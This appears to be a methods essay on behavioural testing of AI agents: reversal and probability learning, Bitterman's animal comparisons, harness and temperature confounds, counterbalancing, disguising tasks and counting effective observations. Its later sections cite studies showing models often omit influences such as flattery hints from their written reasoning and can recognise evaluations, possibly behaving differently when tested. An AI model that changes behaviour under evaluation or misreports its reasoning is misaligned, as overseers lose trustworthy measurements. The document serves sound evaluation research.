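# Behavioural tests for hypothesis testing and goal-directed adjustment in learned AI agents

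## What the tests measure, and what counts as evidence without self-report

Behavioural tests use an AI agent's choices to find out how it makes them. An experimenter sets up a small task, changes one feature, such as which option is rewarded or whether the reward is still worth having, and records what the agent does next. The method comes from the study of animals, which cannot explain their choices. Here it applies to learned agents, which choose actions using a policy acquired in training. A policy maps what the agent has observed to the probability of each available action. Because nobody wrote the policy by hand, an experimenter cannot read a program to find out how the agent will respond when circumstances change.

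Outsiders often have only an agent's behaviour to go on. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many leading models do not release the training data or the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). They compare this to the situation of cognitive psychologists, who have long inferred mental processes from reaction times and patterns of error. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) object in *Position* that current evaluations of agents mostly score performance and ignore the process behind it. This matters because two agents with the same score can work in different ways, and the difference may not show until something in the task changes.

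### An agent that stops using a failing tool

Suppose an agent that runs on a language model looks up the prices of spare parts. Its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools, gives it two catalogues, A and B. Catalogue A returns correct prices for forty lookups. Then an automatic checker begins to reject A's prices, and after two rejections the agent switches to B. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) examines situations of this general kind, in which a tool-using agent has to give up a rule that used to work.

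It is tempting to describe the agent as having suspected a fault and checked. A much plainer mechanism would produce the same switch. Suppose the agent keeps one number V for each catalogue and after every lookup moves it a fraction α of the way towards the result r, which is 1 for an accepted price and 0 for a rejected one:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If α is 0.3 and A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.5, one rejection lowers A to 0.63 and a second lowers it to 0.44, which is below B, so the agent switches. Psychologists call this incremental value learning, and it involves no idea of why A failed. An even simpler tendency to try another tool after an error message would give the same result, and a language model could easily have learned that from technical forums.

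Now suppose the agent's choices depend on a candidate rule, such as "A stopped updating its prices in March". Unlike the two stored numbers, this rule implies that the agent should keep using A for parts whose prices have not changed since the winter, and avoid A for a part listed last week, even though it has never looked up that part there. The agent also has reason to look up a part with an old, stable price next, because the result would distinguish "A is out of date" from "A is broken altogether".

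Goal-directed adjustment depends on different facts. If the customer cancels the order, nobody needs the price, so an agent that consults the catalogues to get the price should stop consulting both. It should also stop if the harness starts pasting the correct price into the prompt whether or not the agent looks it up. An agent could pass both of these checks without any theory of what went wrong with A, and another could investigate A's fault thoroughly but carry on long after the order was cancelled.

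### Definitions that can fail

Here, an agent tests a hypothesis if a candidate rule governs its choices on cases it has not tried, stops governing them when evidence contradicts it, and guides which evidence the agent seeks. A failure to meet any of these conditions would count against the claim. If the agent's choices on untried cases merely follow each option's overall success rate, no rule governs them. If a contradicting outcome changes the agent's choice only on the case where it occurred, and the agent has to relearn every other case separately, it has not dropped a rule. If the agent would have made the same queries whichever rule it was considering, the rule did not guide them.

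All three clauses are necessary because simpler systems can satisfy one or two. A value learner that assigns values to features ("recently listed part") instead of to whole catalogues will generalize to parts it has never looked up. With a high enough α, it will also change course quickly. The search for evidence is less likely to arise by accident, and experimenters can score it from choices alone. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) had people and language models make potions from ingredients, and counted how often a participant tried possible solutions for one goal in a systematic order based on the ingredients' positions. However, a fixed habit of working from left to right would also raise this count. To meet the definition, the order of the search would have to depend on what earlier attempts had ruled out.

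Psychology has a definition of goal-directed action that we can borrow. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* defines such actions as those guided by desire for an outcome and the belief that the action will bring it about. This excludes habits, which form through gradual reinforcement and which a familiar cue can trigger without any anticipation of the result. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* gives a version that experimenters can use, in which the action must depend on both the current value of the goal and the causal link between action and outcome. "Desire" then means sensitivity to the goal's current value and "belief" means sensitivity to the causal link, and an agent can lack either.

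The causal link has a standard measure, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* writes as

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | ¬A),

the probability of the outcome given the action, minus its probability without the action. Say that a lookup ends in an accepted price 80% of the time and that a price turns up unasked 10% of the time. Then ΔP is 0.7. If the harness begins to supply prices unasked 80% of the time, ΔP falls to zero, although lookups end in a price exactly as often as before. A stored value for "look it up" would stay at 0.8 throughout, so an agent that cuts back its lookups must be sensitive to more than that value. The same study compared the contingency people perceived with what they did, and its title records that in obsessive-compulsive disorder the two came apart.

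To test sensitivity to the outcome's value, the experimenter changes that value but not the link between action and outcome. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, people learned to tilt a vending machine one way for one outcome and the other way for another. The experimenters then told them that one outcome was now worth fewer credits and let them choose for a fixed period without feedback. Because participants got no feedback, a preference for the outcome that had kept its value could only come from what they already knew about which tilt produced which outcome.

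A failed test needs to be interpreted as carefully as a passed one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks an ability the task requires, rather than a goal. The study therefore ran standard capability tests before altering the environment. An ability can also vary with details that look irrelevant. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. An experimenter who happened to use lists of 29 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-4's ability to count.

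### Two kinds of agent, and two places where learning can sit

A reinforcement-learning network acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. Many such networks have never processed any text. A language-model agent starts from a network trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. A harness lets it call tools and feeds the results back as text. The two kinds overlap, because developers now also train language models by reward over long sequences of actions, but they differ in their exposure to human writing, which affects what their behaviour can show.

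The agent draws its action from π_θ(a | h), where θ is the weights and h is the history of the session so far. Weight learning changes θ. During in-context adaptation, θ stays fixed and behaviour changes only because h has grown.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied adaptation with and without weight changes in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models played a multi-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. In one condition, the model's weights were frozen and it had to adapt using a list of past choices and rewards in the prompt. In another, reinforcement learning changed the weights, and after 30,000 updates the share of available options that the smallest model tried had risen by 12%. Reinforcement-learning networks can also adapt in context, but usually because their designers trained them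 across many related tasks for that purpose, whereas language models gained the ability from learning to predict text, without anyone intending it.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, separate the two processes with a simple method they call a fresh start, which means opening a new conversation with nothing carried over. This removes whatever the context held but leaves the weights unchanged. A memory file that the harness loads at every start counts as context, so the experimenter has to remove it as well. If the price-finding agent goes back to catalogue A after a fresh start, its switch to B depended on the session's context. Schulz and Scheuber add that the outputs of a model or network are partly random, so two identical copies given the same input can act differently. Experimenters therefore have to repeat comparisons many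 times, ideally against a copy without the history in question.

When an agent changes its behaviour over thousands of weight updates, the result is about a learning rule that engineers wrote, and the speed of the change partly reflects the step size they picked. When an agent with frozen weights changes its behaviour within twenty trials, the result is about a procedure that training produced and nobody designed. It is an open question whether that procedure resembles value learning, inference about a hidden situation, or something without a name. Behavioural tests can contribute most to answering this question.

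Two tasks from animal psychology illustrate such procedures. M. E. Bitterman based his comparisons between species on them. In reversal learning, the agent learns which of two options yields more reward, and then the two swap without warning. The experimenter records how long the agent keeps choosing the formerly better option, and whether it adjusts faster over a series of swaps. In probability learning, two options are rewarded with fixed, unequal probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, over many trials. The experimenter records whether the agent comes to choose the likelier option every time or divides its choices in proportion to the probabilities, which yields less reward.

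### Why the agent's own account does not count

Self-report is anything an agent says about its own beliefs, reasons, goals or confidence. It includes the agent's written reasoning when someone treats that reasoning as evidence of those states. There are two reasons to exclude self-report, even though a language model, unlike a pigeon, can explain its choices at any length and using those explanations would be convenient.

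One difficulty is the training text. Schulz and Scheuber discuss experiments in which a language model scored as anxious on a clinical questionnaire after it was given an account of a traumatic event. The model's training text already describes how people answer such questionnaires after such events, so the score could be an extrapolation from that text without anything resembling anxiety in the model. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce a comparable state in one, and found none that had excluded this explanation. Reports of hypothesis testing have the same problem. Sentences like "Catalogue A may be out of date, let me check" are common in troubleshooting threads, and a model may write one whether or not any such rule governs its next lookup. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing consciousness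 in AI, call language models "anthropomimetic" for this reason, and ask that a reported state show up in what the system does afterwards. The training text may also describe reversal experiments, so choices can have the same problem. But the experimenter can draw up an arbitrary schedule of payoffs that appears in no text, so that the agent has to respond to outcomes it could not have read about.

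The other reason is that an agent's choices can differ from what its reasoning recommends. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out and follow the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, a standard method for bandit tasks that scores each option by its average reward plus a bonus for having been tried rarely. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each. The researchers extracted the calculated values from its written reasoning and counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right option highest, which 87% did. Yet even with a correct calculation, the model chose the greedy option, the best among those already tried, 58% of the time, and the option that the algorithm recommended 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.) Someone who read only the reasoning would credit this agent with well-directed exploration. The gap was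 visible only because the researchers scored choices separately. They tested no large frontier models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current ones.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge a known influence on their answers. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions and inserted six kinds of hints, including one designed to invite flattery of the user. From 41,832 runs, he selected the cases in which a hint had changed the answer and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A cruder keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary thinking text, but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. The measured acknowledgement rate also depends on how cases are classified, as three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases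 gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to experiments like Young's. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and observes that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part in reaching it. If so, acknowledgement rates are a poor measure of faithfulness. But the objection also weakens the case for using reasoning as evidence, because a reader cannot infer what drove a choice from a text that may omit a real cause and mention a hint that had no effect.

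Stated judgements raise the same problem as stated reasons. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 figures on illness among hospital staff, 18% of whom worked in surgical wards. Burnout affected 8% of surgical staff and 16% of the rest, so the overall rate was 0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 16, or about 14.6%. The same calculation for anxiety gives about 10.5%. The model put 99.96% of its weight on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question asking for the probability of anxiety. But when it had to complete a sentence naming a staff member's most likely condition, it put 99.08% on anxiety, the less likely of the two.

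Self-reports can still be informative. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on examples of choices (between flats, for instance) that followed randomly generated preferences, without ever showing the models those preferences. They estimated from 5,000 new choices how heavily each model weighed each attribute, then asked the models in separate sessions to state those weights. Stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the models were not just guessing from common sense. Training the models to report their weights raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The reports were still only partly accurate, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 leaves nearly half of it unexplained.

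The design also shows that behavioural evidence has to come first, since Plunkett and colleagues needed the choices to grade the reports. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as mixed the wider evidence that models have privileged access to their own inner states. A report that an experimenter has checked against choices in one task might reasonably serve as a prediction in the next, but an unchecked report still needs to be tested.

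### Where the line runs

When an agent acts by writing, some of its words have to count as actions. An action is a selection from the options the task offers, with consequences in the task. In the bandit tasks of Schmied and colleagues, the model wrote some reasoning and then a line naming a coloured button. A small program extracted the colour and ignored the rest, so the word "green" on that line was a button press. When the program found no valid choice, it substituted a random one. This would be a problem in a test of switching because random choices look like exploration, so invalid outputs need their own category.

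The same rule settles less obvious cases. Self-reports include saying that it is 80% confident and stating the rule behind a set of examples, even when the task asks the agent for that rule. Actions include staking 80 points that the agent forfeits if wrong, making a scored prediction about an untried example, and calling catalogue B, whatever comment goes with the call.

Written reasoning can stay in the test as part of the agent's processing. Forbidding it changes the agent being studied. With ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 tried 65% of them when it could reason in writing and about 25% when it could not. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the reasoning, tracks their effect on what follows, and links the text's causal role to the difficulty of the task. An experimenter can likewise allow the reasoning, cut it short or corrupt it, and measure how the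 choices change. The reasoning is then an experimental condition and the choices are still the measurement, so the agent should not be credited with testing a hypothesis just because its reasoning contains one. The experimenter should also describe the harness, because some harnesses return earlier reasoning to the model at each step and others delete it. Any returned text is part of the history from which the agent makes its next choice.

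## Setting up a test that treats different agents fairly

Two agents can take the same test under conditions that suit only one of them. Comparative psychologists argued over this problem for decades, starting with an attempt to show that species differ in how they learn. In *The Evolution of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 1965), M. E. Bitterman drew on experiments with animals from fish to monkeys and concluded that their intelligence differs in kind. Most people had assumed that it differs in degree.

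### "Ratlike" and "fishlike" animals

Bitterman distrusted comparisons of learning speed, because a monkey may learn a task in fewer trials than a cat and still learn it in the same way. Macphail (1987) recounts in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that Bitterman instead asked whether the same variables affected different species in the same way.

Bitterman relied on reversal learning and probability learning. Rats that went through a series of reversals handled the later ones better, but his goldfish did not. *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) describes goldfish in a probability learning task that chose red on about 70% of trials when red was rewarded 70% of the time and green 30%, with no pattern from one choice to the next. Rhesus monkeys on a 70:30 problem tended to choose the better colour every time. Bitterman classed improvement and maximizing as "ratlike",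 and no improvement and random matching as "fishlike".

Each task had a spatial version, in which the animal chose between positions, and a visual version, in which it chose by appearance. The results, as Macphail summarizes them, were:

| | Reversal, spatial | Reversal, visual | Probability, spatial | Probability, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike |
| Rat | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike |
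| Pigeon | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike | fishlike |
| Turtle | ratlike | fishlike | ratlike | fishlike |
| Fish | fishlike | fishlike | fishlike | fishlike |

The pigeon results show why Bitterman needed both tasks, since pigeons behaved like rats on visual reversals but like fish on visual probability learning.

Bitterman read the table as a progression up a "phyletic scale". Hodos and Campbell objected in 1969 that no such scale exists. Living species are at the tips of a branching tree, so a rat is not a higher animal than a goldfish, and a row of distantly related species does not trace the evolution of intelligence. Bitterman replied that a trait shared by living species probably came from their common ancestor, unless they evolved it separately. He added that any difference between two species at least shows that learning has diverged somewhere.

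Macphail accepted the objection about evolution but defended the comparisons on other grounds, which matter more for AI. Suppose that goldfish and rats form simple associations equally well, but only rats improve over a series of reversals. The improvement must then depend on something that simple association does not require, and this would be a discovery about rats regardless of how they are related to fish. A neural network and a person have no common lineage, but a difference between them could be informative in the same way, provided that it is a difference in how they learn. Bitterman's classification had difficulty meeting this condition, and he later retracted the claim that goldfish never improve over reversals.

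### When the conditions explain the difference

A fish might fail a test that a rat passes because the fish is less hungry or finds the lights harder to tell apart. Bitterman recognized this in 1965, and *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) quotes his examples of such "contextual variables": sensory demand, motor demand, degree of hunger and attractiveness of reward.

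A well-known example comes from a task closely related to reversal learning, in which an animal solves a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects. According to Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, Harlow's monkeys in 1949 improved from about 65% correct on the second trial of a problem to about 98% after some 60 problems. Rats working with similar objects reached only about 75% on trials 2 to 10, even after 78 problems. When Slotnick and Katz replaced the objects with odours, rats improved so much faster that they rivalled the monkeys. In *A Comparison of Visual and Olfactory Stimuli in Reversal Learning with Pigeons*, by contrast, pigeons given visual cues improved over repeated reversals, while those given odours did not.

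Nobody can make a rat and a goldfish equally hungry, because there is no common scale for their hunger. Bitterman's remedy was to vary such conditions systematically instead of trying to equate them. For example, once food stops, rats that received it on only half of their training trials usually keep responding longer than rats that received it on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, do the opposite. Bitterman describes an experiment that tested mouthbreeders at two levels of hunger and found the same result at both, so differences in hunger are unlikely to explain why the fish differ from the rats. Abramson (2023) still teaches the method in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*.

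Its weakness is that the list of possible contextual variables is endless. Macphail and Bitterman disagreed about what follows from this. Rats slow down sharply when a large reward shrinks, and end up slower than rats that only ever received the small one. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to four kept swimming as fast as before. Macphail suspected that the test conditions explained the difference, since rats also fail to show the effect with some rewards, such as sugar solution in a runway. Bitterman replied that goldfish had failed to show it with pellets, worms and liquid food, and with several kinds of response. Macphail still held that psychologists should assume no difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates until someone demonstrated one. Another respondent, Andreas Elepfandt, pointed out that too few tests to establish a difference are also too few to establish that there is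 none. Bitterman's rule of thumb is more useful than assuming by default that there is or isn't a difference. He treated a failure as stronger evidence when it persists across a wider range of conditions, and when the other species succeeds across a wider range.

Variables can also interact. Colombo and Scarf review experiments in which pigeons had to choose whichever of two images matched a sample. Birds that had to peck the sample 10 or 20 times before the choices appeared applied the rule to new images, but birds that had to peck it once or not at all did not. A later team required 20 pecks and still found no transfer, because they had trained their birds with two images instead of the three used in the earlier study. Two images produce only four possible layouts, which a pigeon can memorize, while three produce 12. With 20 pecks and three images, the pigeons performed like monkeys. A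 test that met only one of these conditions would have suggested that pigeons lack the concept.

### Varying the prompt and the harness

With language models, the harness can distort a comparison in the same way that hunger can with animals. Suppose a model plays a set of small video games and has to work out the rules. It scores 60% on a standard harness that the testers use for every model, and 95% on a second harness with context-management features designed by the model's developer. Someone who saw only the first score might attribute the missing points to a limited ability to discover rules.

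Testing every model with the standard harness would give them all the same conditions, but the harness may not suit them all equally well, just as the same objects may not suit rats and monkeys equally well. It is also unclear which feature of the second harness raised the score, because the whole harness changed at once. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the features separately and in combination.

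Testing many combinations of settings is much easier with AI agents than with fish. Crossing four pairs of option labels with two orders, three sets of instructions, two ways of displaying the history, two answer formats and two temperatures gives 192 combinations. Running ten sessions of each would take 1,920 sessions, which is infeasible with goldfish but often affordable with a model. If that costs too much, the experimenter can draw the settings at random for each session. With 200 sessions, each setting that has two values still gets about 100 sessions at each value, although there will be too few sessions per combination to find every interaction like the one in the pigeons.

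When people and a language model take the same test, the experimenter should give both the same instructions and practice. In a reversal task, telling only the model that "the better option may change" reveals the task's structure to the model but not to the people. Giving practice trials only to the people also makes the tasks different. Even with identical wording, a person usually has to remember earlier outcomes, while a language model may have all of them in its prompt. The experimenter can show some of the people a written log, remove older outcomes from some of the model's prompts, and see whether the difference between people and model remains. Both should also be given the same goal, such as earning as many points as possible, because an agent that is trying to predict each outcome has no reason to treat points as the measure of success.

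The physical details of a task can affect how people choose. Huang, Xu and Wilson (2026), in *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior*, gave 90 people two versions of a 70:30 reversal task, one in which they reached for neighbouring laptops and one in which they walked between laptops in different places. Accuracy did not differ between the versions. But people who did the walking version first repeated their previous choice more often when they switched to the stationary one, while those who began with the stationary version showed no significant change. We cannot use a study of people to estimate how large such effects are in AI, but it does show that a change of format can affect one measure and not another, so an experimenter who measures only accuracy may miss an effect. AI experimenters can at least avoid order effects by resetting the agent before each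 condition.

The display of the history can create perseveration by itself. Suppose the harness shows running totals, and that option A has paid on 16 of 20 tries and option B on 4 of 20. The options then swap, so that A pays 20% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing A, then after n more tries its expected total is

(16 + 0.2n) / (20 + n).

After 40 more tries, A's overall success rate has fallen from 80% to 40%, but it never reaches B's 20%, so an agent that picks the option with the better total would usually stay with A indefinitely. If the harness lists the outcomes in order, the same agent can see that A has mostly failed recently. A fair test includes both displays, or at least does not penalise the agent for failing to use information that the totals leave out.

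In long sessions, the prompt is much longer by the third reversal than it was at the first, and the harness may have started to shorten or delete old trials. Slow adjustment could then come from the length of the prompt. To test for this, the experimenter can vary when the reversals happen, pad some early prompts with irrelevant text, and compare the results with sessions without reversals.

The answer format also affects choices. Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 tried far more of the available buttons when it could reason in writing than when it could not. One-word answers and written reasoning should therefore be separate conditions. A one-word limit puts the model at a disadvantage if people had unlimited time to think, but it may be the closer match if they had to answer within a second.

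Sampling temperature controls how random the model's output is. Before it produces a word, the model assigns a probability to each candidate, and the temperature T sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the software draws one. If a model gives a one-word answer and assigns probability p to the better option at T = 1, then at another temperature that option's probability becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

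With p = 0.7, the model picks the better option 70% of the time at T = 1 and about 84% of the time at T = 0.5, and the rate approaches 100% as T approaches zero. The same network would therefore look like Bitterman's goldfish at T = 1 and like his monkeys near T = 0. Where the provider allows it, the experimenter should record the model's choice probabilities directly or test several temperatures.

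Invalid answers can also bias a comparison. Suppose a model gives 200 answers after a reversal. Forty are refusals or name no available option, and 100 of the other 160 are correct. The model scores 62.5% if the experimenter drops the invalid answers and 50% if they count as errors. If all 40 had been correct, the score would have been 70%. The experimenter should choose a rule before seeing the data and report the number of invalid answers in each condition, especially if invalid answers cluster after the reversal. The experimenter can also ask the model to try again, but the failed attempt and the request then become part of the model's history.

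### An agent that always picks "left"

Suppose an agent answers "left" on every trial, regardless of the outcome. The experimenter makes left the better option for 50 trials, then switches to right. In this simplified example, the better option is always rewarded. The agent scores 100% before the reversal and 0% after it. This looks like perfect learning followed by perfect perseveration, although the agent has learned nothing.

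The solution is to counterbalance by making the right-hand option the better one at the start of half the sessions. The table compares this agent with one that learns the first rule and keeps following it.

| Agent | Better option at start | Correct before reversal | Correct after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks left | left | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks left | right | 0% | 100% |
| Learns once, then perseverates | left | 100% | 0% |
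| Learns once, then perseverates | right | 100% | 0% |

The first agent averages 50% across the two starting sides, both before and after the reversal. An agent that guesses at random would have the same averages, so the experimenter should also look at the results for each starting side separately.

Weaker biases are harder to notice. Suppose an agent picks left on 30% of trials regardless of which side is better, chooses correctly on the rest, and adjusts to a reversal at once. If left is better at the start, its score falls from 100% to 70% after the reversal, and it appears to have trouble with reversals. If right is better at the start, its score rises from 70% to 100%. The average across the two starting conditions is 85% both before and after the reversal, which correctly shows that the reversal doesn't reduce the agent's performance.

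For a language model, an option's "side" can mean its label or its position in the list. The option called "A" usually comes first, so an agent that always chooses A may prefer either the letter or the position. Shuffling the list on every trial separates the two. The labels should also vary, since a model may have learned from text that "A" or "1" tends to be the better choice, or that a button called "green" should be pressed. Nonsense words avoid the obvious associations, but a model may still prefer one of them, so each word should name the better option equally often.

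### A task the model may have read about

A language model may well have been trained on the paper that an experiment comes from, along with a textbook chapter and a forum post explaining the best strategy, whereas human participants have rarely read the paper. Suppose two slot machines pay out 70% and 30% of the time. Published experiments often swap these odds partway through, so a model could switch machines quickly after a swap because of its training data, without having learned much from its own outcomes.

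To disguise the task, the experimenter keeps the schedule of outcomes roughly the same and changes everything that identifies it. The slot machines could become two couriers, one of which delivers on time more often. The probabilities can be 73% and 24% instead of 70% and 30%, and the couriers can swap them after an irregular number of parcels. Including a schedule that makes the well-known strategy of "stay after a win, switch after a loss" wrong also helps. If a late delivery always means that the same courier will be on time next, switching after a late delivery is a mistake. An agent that has memorized the strategy will keep switching, while an agent that learns from the deliveries can stop.

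A cover story can itself affect the agent's behaviour. For example, a model may drop a courier after one late delivery only because people write angry reviews of late couriers. The experimenter should therefore use several cover stories and include the undisguised task as a condition. If the agent switches quickly with slot machines but slowly with couriers, seed merchants and bus routes, familiarity with the classic task is a plausible cause.

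A more direct check is to show the model, in separate sessions, the disguised instructions and the first few outcomes, before any reversal, and ask it to predict whether the better option will change. Half of these openings come from sessions with a reversal and half from otherwise similar sessions without one. Nothing in the openings reveals which is which, so a model that nearly always predicts a change already had that expectation before the session. The model should stake points on its prediction so that the check does not rely on self-report.

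Disguising a test is meant to prevent a model from reciting a solution to one famous experiment. No disguise can remove the model's general knowledge that circumstances change, and there is no reason to try, since people have that knowledge too.

### A task that looks like a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested without recognizing the particular test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by asking models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. It scored their judgements by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people found evaluations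 easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats, which is a problem for testing agents that use tools.

The models in that study are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Simple choice tasks are also among the easiest tests to recognize, because few people ask an assistant to press one of two buttons 100 times for points. A model that recognizes the test might explore more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or make the choices the experimenter seems to want.

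Hiding the choices inside plausible work makes this less likely. The courier task could run inside a shipping tool with ordinary file names, occasional misspellings, and parcels that differ in weight and destination. To check the disguise, the experimenter mixes transcripts of the task with transcripts of real shipping work and asks fresh copies of the model to rate each one, as Needham and colleagues did. An AUC near 0.5 means the model could not tell them apart when asked, while 0.8 means the disguise failed. Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested is less reliable. Young's results on hints showed how often a model leaves out something that influenced it, so a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test.

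An agent may recognise a test without choosing differently, and the experimenter can check this by varying what the agent is told. Some sessions can include a line stating that this is a test, others a line stating that the work is live, and others neither. If the agent adjusts equally well after a reversal in all three, awareness of being tested probably matters little for that measure. If the first two differ, a result from sessions without either line will depend on what the model assumed. This is Bitterman's method again, but it varies belief about the situation instead of hunger. The agent may not believe the added line, so a null result is more convincing when the disguise has also passed the rating check.

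### How many observations are 200 runs?

Suppose an experimenter runs one model 200 times and it adjusts quickly after a reversal in 120 runs, or 60%. If every run starts fresh with the same prompt and the sampling is random, the runs are independent observations of how this model responds to this prompt. They count as only one observation of how language models in general respond, because only one model was tested. They also provide little evidence about other wordings of the task. If the temperature is so low that almost every run comes out the same, the 200 runs give little more information than one run would.

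The right unit therefore depends on the claim. Trials within a session are never independent in these tasks, because each choice draws on earlier outcomes, so the session is the smallest safe unit. For a claim about the task in general, the experimenter needs many versions of the task. For a claim about a class of models, the units are models, and two that one company trained from the same base provide less independent evidence than two unrelated ones. Independent units are easier to get with small reinforcement-learning networks, because an experimenter can train 20 of them from different random starting weights, and each is a separate learner, roughly as each goldfish is.

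A standard formula from survey statistics shows what this costs. If the experimenter uses several wordings with m runs each, and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between wordings, the effective number of observations is

total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 10 wordings, 20 runs of each and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 30 independent runs. The 95% margin of error around the 60% grows from about 7 percentage points to about 18. More runs with the same wordings hardly help, because the effective number of runs can never exceed 10/0.3, or about 33. But 100 wordings with two runs each, also 200 runs in total, are equivalent to about 154 independent runs. An experimenter with a fixed number of runs should nearly always use them to test more versions of the task.

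The same reasoning applies to comparisons with people. The 90 participants in the study by Huang and colleagues differed in lasting ways, since those who tended to repeat their choices in one version of the task also tended to do so in the other. Two hundred runs of one model with one prompt differ only through random sampling. If the runs vary less than the participants did, that is closer to finding that one person is consistent, and it does not mean that AI agents in general are more alike than people.

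### Checking ability before disposition

Perseveration is an agent's tendency to keep choosing the formerly better option when it could switch. Before reporting it, the experimenter has to show that the agent could have switched. An agent may instead keep choosing that option because it misreads the outcomes or loses track of them in a long prompt. Studies of goal-directedness in language models begin with capability checks for this reason.

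The check should use the same harness, labels and prompt length as the main test, since an ability that appears in a short, tidy prompt may disappear in a long one. The experimenter can ask which option the agent chose on trial 17 and whether that choice was rewarded, using separate sessions so that the questions do not affect the choices under study. The experimenter can also tell the agent that the better option has just changed from A to B. If the agent still picks A, the cause cannot be a failure to detect the reversal. The agent may be misreading the labels, following some instruction about A, or failing to connect its answer to the reward.

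The experimenter should set the pass mark in advance and apply it to every agent, including people. If an agent fails, the experimenter should first look for a format in which it passes, as Slotnick and Katz did when they gave their rats odours. If the agent fails in a wide range of formats, that is evidence that it lacks the ability, and its reversal scores should not be read as evidence of stubbornness. If an agent passes and still perseverates across labels, cover stories and harnesses, the perseveration needs an explanation.

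## Reversal learning: how an agent reacts when the better option changes

In a reversal task, the better and the worse option swap without warning, and the agent can discover the change only from its own wins and losses. Slow adjustment is easy to observe but harder to explain, because an agent that ignores losses and one that reasonably attributes them to chance can make the same choices for quite a while.

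### Choosing a schedule

The first phase, acquisition, lasts until the agent reaches a criterion, such as picking the better option on eight of the last ten trials. An agent that never reaches the criterion has learned nothing that a reversal could upset, so its later choices are poor evidence about flexibility. Once the agent reaches the criterion, the experimenter switches which option is better, waits for the agent to reach the criterion again, and can repeat the cycle many times.

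If the better option always gives a reward and the worse one never does, a single missing reward proves that the two have swapped. The best policy is then to repeat a choice after a reward and switch after no reward, which requires remembering only the last trial. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 people and three macaques on this version of the task in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*. The people switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and the macaques after 71%.

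When rewards are probabilistic, even the better option sometimes loses. Sang and colleagues also ran a version in which one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. They simulated policies that switch after a set number of losses in a row, and switching after two earned the most reward. People did almost as well as this policy, choosing the better option on 71.6% of trials compared with its 73.9%. Frequent switching after losses is therefore a sign of good adjustment in the first version and of overreaction in the second, and there is no single human rate to compare an AI agent with.

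If the options swap every 20 trials, an agent can learn to predict the swap by counting trials. Giving every trial the same small chance of a swap prevents this. Some experimenters instead swap the options when the agent reaches the criterion, which ensures that it has something to unlearn. But a fast learner then faces more reversals than a slow one in the same number of trials, so their total rewards are no longer comparable.

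A single reversal shows how an agent reacts to a change that nothing earlier in the session led it to expect, but it yields only one observation per session. A series of reversals yields more observations and can reveal improvement from one reversal to the next, as Bitterman found in rats. By the fifth reversal, though, the agent may have learned to expect reversals, so the experimenter should report the first one separately.

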